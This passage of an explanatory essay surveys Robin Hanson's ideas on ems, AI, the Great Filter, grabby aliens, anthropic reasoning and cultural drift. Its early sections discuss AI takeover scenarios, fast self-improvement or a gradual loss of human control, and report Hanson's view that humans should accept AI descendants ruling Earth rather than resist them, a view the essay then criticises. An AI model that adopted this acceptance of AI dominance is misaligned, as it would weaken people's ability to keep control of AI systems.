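Much of the economics also applies to AI. A trained AI model can be copied for little more than the cost of its hardware, so the $2 example still works. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that if land or some other necessity is scarce and investment can't quickly supply more of it, each extra worker adds less, and wages for humans who compete with such systems could fall below what they need to live. Hanson's inferences from ems being people, such as those about their friendships, careers and retirement, don't carry over to AI.

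### Are AIs our descendants?

In early 2023 Hanson told the writer Richard Hanania that the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world is below 1 percent. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone. In the scenario Hanson considers so unlikely, one obscure AI project improves itself so fast that it takes over the world before anyone can react, and its goals change completely along the way.

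In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania says Hanson's main argument is that nothing like this has happened before. A large company is already a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than any one person. It can also improve itself, but it does so slowly and alongside many rivals. People already use software to write better software, and investors already look for whatever can be improved most cheaply, so Hanson sees no reason to expect one project to find a huge shortcut that everyone else has missed. If there are many powerful AIs, each will also have to respect the limits the others set.

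The comparison with companies is only partly reassuring, because companies run on human employees, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A company of AIs would have neither check. Hanson's figure also covers less than it seems to. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that within a few centuries the economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months or faster. Humans could lose control in such an economy without any single AI taking over, and Hanson told Hanania that he expects artificial life to rule the Earth eventually.

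He thinks we should accept this as parents do. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Hanson, 2023) argues that we should let our artificial descendants adapt to their new worlds and choose what to become. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes him as saying that future AIs are "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. Natural selection favors creatures that help their descendants, even very strange ones, so he thinks fighting future AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

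*Are AIs really our descendants?*, a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas spread, objects that Hanson misses the basic distinction between genes and culture. AIs learn from human writing, but they carry none of our genes, and the instincts Hanson appeals to evolved because they helped genes spread. Even if AIs did count as descendants, what natural selection favors is not a guide to what we ought to do.

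AIs could also displace people in the middle of their lives, whereas children usually take over as their parents age and die. Someone can fear this without being prejudiced against strange descendants, since they would also object to human children who planned to rob or kill them. *The Age of Em* accepts that parents may disown children who sufficiently oppose their values, and asks only that they first try hard to see the children's point of view.

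Hanson responds by asking which values people are afraid of losing. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a discussion in which another speaker worried about AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson pointed out that people already want to make a profit. But people also want other things, and the speaker was worried about AIs that want only profit.

Hanson's case for treating our successors as family is much stronger for ems than for today's AI. An em would have the mental habits of the person it came from, while language models, in Carroll's view, don't think as humans do.

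Carroll is closer to Hanson on the pace of change. In March 2024 he recorded another solo episode, number 270, about how technology may transform human life. He asked whether change would level off, continue smoothly or accelerate to a singularity, and he took seriously the possibility of a sharp transition to a new equilibrium. Hanson also expects a sharp transition, but he thinks the em era that follows might last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

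## What does Hanson expect of aliens and of our distant descendants?

Hanson thinks alien civilizations already hold nearly half of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. He infers this mainly because we see no signs of life in the sky and humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. He bases his forecasts about our descendants on competition, arguing that those who spread will outnumber those who stay home, whatever most people want.

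### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998) observes in *The Great Filter* that species on Earth, including humans, move into empty territory whenever they can. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but Europeans explored instead. A few colonists are enough to settle a new place, even if everyone else is content to stay where they are. So if humans learn to travel between the stars, some will probably go, and within a million years they could be spreading outward at close to the speed of light.

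Colonists would also change what they found. They might surround stars with solar collectors or take them apart for materials, and astronomers would notice. But astronomers can explain what they see as dead matter obeying simple physical laws. Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in our past has produced a civilization that spread like this. The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all stars from producing one.

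Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star to an expanding civilization, including the first cells, sex and tool-using animals with big brains. Only the last step, expansion, is still ahead of us. If one of the earlier steps is almost impossible, humans have been very lucky and may have a long future. If those steps were all easy, something ahead of us, such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, probably stops civilizations like ours. He therefore thinks that evidence of alien life would be bad news, though worth having.

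The astronomer Avi Loeb isn't troubled that we haven't heard from aliens. He told Carroll in *Avi Loeb on Taking Aliens Seriously* (episode 131) that we are probably not alone, because about half of sun-like stars have an Earth-sized planet at a distance where water could be liquid. He said aliens may take no more interest in us than a pedestrian takes in ants. Carroll said he had always been most impressed by the version of the puzzle involving self-copying machines. If anyone had ever built a probe that could reach a solar system, copy itself and send the copies on, the galaxy would soon be full of probes. Loeb answered that astronomers would struggle to spot probes a few tens of meters across.

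That is a fair answer if the probes only look around, but it works less well for Hanson's colonists, who would come for matter and energy whether or not we were interesting.

### Why humans seem early

Some of the steps may be "hard", meaning that they take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet has only 1 billion. The chance of completing it is about 1 in 100, and a planet with twice as long has about twice the chance. If life must complete two such steps in order, doubling the time roughly quadruples the chance. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing by time t grows as t to the power n, as long as it stays small. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has 10⁶, or a million, times the chance.

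Hanson estimates n using an odd fact about hard steps. When all of them are completed in the time available, each takes about as long as the others, and about that much time is left over. His example is a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, so the burglar nearly always fails. But when all five open within the hour, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes, and about 14 minutes are left at the end.

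Earth will probably stay habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. If the gaps between hard steps each last 1.1 billion years, there have been about 4 steps. But life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, and gaps of that length would mean 12 or 13 steps. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) take 6 as a cautious middle figure for the number of hard steps (n) and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

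This makes our arrival look strangely early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilizations should arise around them, far in the future. With n at 6, humans are in about the first 11 percent of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets last more than a trillion years, we are in the first 1 percent.

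The planets of small stars may be bad places to live, because many suffer from violent flares or keep one side always facing the star. Hanson and his co-authors reply that these problems would rule out advanced life only if such life had to arise much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of them would matter little.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and his coauthors explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly changes the space it occupies and stops other civilizations from arising there. If grabby civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years, nobody will evolve around a small star a trillion years from now, because one of them will already have taken the planet. Every civilization that arises independently must do so before that deadline, and our date is ordinary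 compared with theirs.

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has begun in a given galaxy-sized region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has already reached the region. Each civilization expands at speed s until it meets a neighbor. The model has only three unknowns, n, k and s, and the estimate of n comes from Earth's history.

The timescale k determines how early grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilization soon, and that our date is typical of the dates when such civilizations begin. They think the date can be used this way even if we never expand, and compare this to judging the gravity on a strange planet. If you feel that you could jump 1.3 meters there, compared with half a meter on Earth, you can work out without jumping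 that you are probably somewhere like Mars.

Hanson and his co-authors estimate the expansion speed s from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, aliens who set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years after the first light from their expansion. Anyone living here would have that long to see them coming. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the warning would last only about 110 million years. If grabby civilizations were slow, most newcomers would see at least one, usually covering an area of sky much larger than the full moon. Because we see none, Hanson and his co-authors conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

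On these estimates, grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. When we first meet one depends mostly on n. The middle half of the simulated waits runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years if n is 6, and from about 190 million to 880 million years if n is 12.

Quiet civilizations, which never expand, could be much more common than grabby ones and still be rare near us. To expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy, you have to assume more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. To expect one there now, you have to assume more than 10 million, even if each lasts a million years. At that ratio, a civilization like ours would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of ever spreading. People who are hopeful about humanity's future in space should therefore expect radio astronomers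 to find nobody nearby.

All of this assumes that grabby aliens are easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without much changing how the sky looks. One infrared survey for galaxies full of waste heat from alien industry found no obvious cases, which counts only against aliens that are easy to see. Hanson and his co-authors allow that aliens may be hard to see, and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky. But in that case, the empty sky no longer shows that the aliens expand quickly. If they expanded at half the speed, each civilization would end up with an eighth as many galaxies.

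### Were there any hard steps?

In 2021 Hanson and his co-authors knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues have since published one, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). One of them, Adam Frank, has discussed aliens as a guest of Carroll's.

The main reason to think a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once, but other cases may have died out and left no trace. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants took in bacteria that became chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that turn sunlight into food. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants.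 If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognize them as a second case.

The first success may also prevent a second. For example, new forms of life might start now and then, but existing microbes might outcompete them.

Mills and his co-authors have another explanation for why humans took so long to appear. People need at least half as much oxygen as the air holds today, and Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9 percent of its history. On this account, we couldn't have evolved until oxygen levels rose, so our late appearance doesn't show that we were lucky.

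They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose a test. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich air is common on older Earth-like planets. If oxygen is rare there, either photosynthesis or the slow build-up of oxygen may have been a hard step.

Without hard steps, humanity's early arrival is much less surprising, so there is less need for a deadline to explain it. In S. Jay Olson's earlier model, described in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), humans arrive only slightly before the average date even if nobody ever expands. But it then becomes harder to explain why we see no aliens. If evolution readily produces creatures like us, something must stop them from spreading, which is bad news for us by Hanson's original argument.

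A middle position is that oxygen caused some of the delay but some steps were still hard. Hanson noticed in 1998 that large complex cells appear in the fossil record just as oxygen became plentiful, and he doubted that a hard step happened at that moment. A hard step could have happened earlier, in a population too small to leave fossils, and had no visible effect until oxygen levels rose.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, discuss this criticism but still argue for a Great Filter, which they place at the genetic code and at symbolic language. A code is useless without something to read it, and in living cells the genes also carry the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. The code and its reader therefore have to arise together, which is hard to do through small improvements. If these were the only two hard steps, a planet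 that stayed habitable ten times as long would be a hundred times as likely to produce a civilization, instead of a million times. Humans would still be in roughly the first tenth of civilizations to appear if planets can last 20 billion years.

### Can our own date be evidence?

Hanson and his co-authors argue that our early date is evidence for grabby aliens, roughly as in this example. Two possible universes each have ten early civilizations like ours. In the first, 990 more arise later around small stars. In the second, grabby aliens take those planets first, so the 990 never exist. If we are a random pick from the civilizations that arise on their own, our chance of being early is 1 percent in the first universe and 100 percent in the second. In this example, our early date favors grabby aliens by 100 to 1.

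Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, asks why the pick should exclude the grabby aliens. If they settle a million worlds and each world counts once, our chance of being one of the ten early civilizations in their universe is only about 1 in 100,000. Our date then favors the universe without them by about 1,000 to 1. Barta considers several ways out, such as the possibility that only machines expand or that grabby aliens aren't conscious, and finds none appealing.

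A simpler reply is that Hanson's model is about when civilizations begin, and a colony isn't a new beginning. This makes the calculation consistent, but it doesn't explain why we should think of ourselves as a random pick from beginnings rather than from everyone who ever lives. One could also decline to treat ourselves as a random pick from any group. Both universes contain ten civilizations like ours, so finding ourselves in one of them is no evidence for either universe over the other.

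Carroll discussed this kind of problem with the philosopher Adam Elga on episode 345, in February 2026. He gave the example of two theories that both fit everything we observe, but in one of them the universe is much bigger. Someone might argue that the bigger universe is more likely because it had more chances to produce a person like them. Carroll said there is no agreed way to decide whether this reasoning is good.

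Elga imagined a transporter that makes one copy of you on a ship where something pleasant is about to happen, and a hundred copies on ships where something unpleasant is about to happen. You know exactly what the machine will do, but it isn't obvious how frightened you should be when you step in, because you could treat the unpleasant outcome as an even chance or as a near certainty.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating probabilities. If so, our date can't support the grabby model in the way Hanson and his co-authors suppose, and their estimate of when we will meet aliens loses its basis. Adlam's objection doesn't affect the argument that some civilizations would expand if they could, because that argument doesn't depend on our date.

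The choice of method also affects where we should expect the Great Filter. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. Its example has three equally likely worlds. In two, the filter comes before our stage, and only one civilization in each gets as far as we have. In the third, the filter comes later, and three civilizations get this far. Knowing that we have reached this stage raises the chance that the filter is ahead of us from 1 in 3 to 3 in 5. With a realistic number of planets, the chance would be far higher.

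### What competition does to descendants

Hanson forecasts both aliens and our descendants in much the same way, by asking which behavior will spread. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, the guest on episode 188, also relies on natural selection. In his book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, he argues that it should work on other planets as it does here, and uses it to suggest how alien animals might move, communicate and live in groups.

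The method is more reliable for animals than for civilizations, because animals can't agree to stop competing. Hanson himself expects expansion only if a society is competitive enough for many of its members to hold different views and act on them. In such a society, he thinks colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to reproduce will be outnumbered. The people at the frontier would then be descended from those who were best at getting there first, whatever the society that launched them had valued.

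Hanson and colleagues doubt that anyone could coordinate well enough to prevent this over such distances. Even from the nearest star, a reply to a message takes more than eight years. But a government could much more easily enforce a ban on the first ship while everyone still lived around one star. It would have to maintain the ban for a very long time, since a single successful escape could defeat it.

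### Cultural drift

Hanson has recently worried more about too little competition than too much. In *Beware Cultural Drift*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, he argues that selection among cultures has become too weak to weed out harmful norms. People mostly copy the norms of those around them without knowing which ones help. Such copying was reasonably safe when the world had many small, poor cultures, because those with bad norms tended to shrink or disappear. Today there are fewer and larger cultures, and wealth and peace protect them from many of their mistakes, so a harmful norm can spread across much of the world before anyone suffers from it.

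His main example is falling fertility. In a rich country, women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep the population steady. At 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after three generations fewer than a third as many people are born. Hanson expects a shrinking population to innovate less, and thinks that small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace today's dominant culture. The Amish population has been doubling about every 20 years. If that continued for two centuries, there would be about a thousand times as many Amish, though they probably couldn't grow that much and still farm and live apart as they do now.

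Low fertility has other possible causes, including contraception, the cost of housing and better opportunities for women, and people have good reason to want some of these. Cultures also spread by persuasion, so a culture with few children can last if it keeps attracting other people's children, as cities have long attracted migrants from the countryside.

Hanson is relaxed about strange AI descendants because he expects competition to go on shaping AIs, but he fears that our own norms are changing with little to correct them.

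William MacAskill, the guest on episode 207, is more concerned with what we owe future people than with predicting what they will be like. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that their lives matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that we can make their lives go better. One of his main fears is that a single set of values will become permanently dominant, perhaps with the help of AI, before people have had time to learn whether those values are good. He thinks the abolition of slavery might easily not have happened, so he doesn't assume that the right values will prevail on their own.

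MacAskill and Hanson both worry that a shrinking population would slow innovation, and both want the world to keep a variety of cultures. But MacAskill wants variety so that people can compare ways of life and adopt better ones, while Hanson wants it because selection requires variation. If a culture grows quickly because it keeps girls out of school, it is adapting well by Hanson's test, but MacAskill would have good reason to hope that it doesn't prevail.
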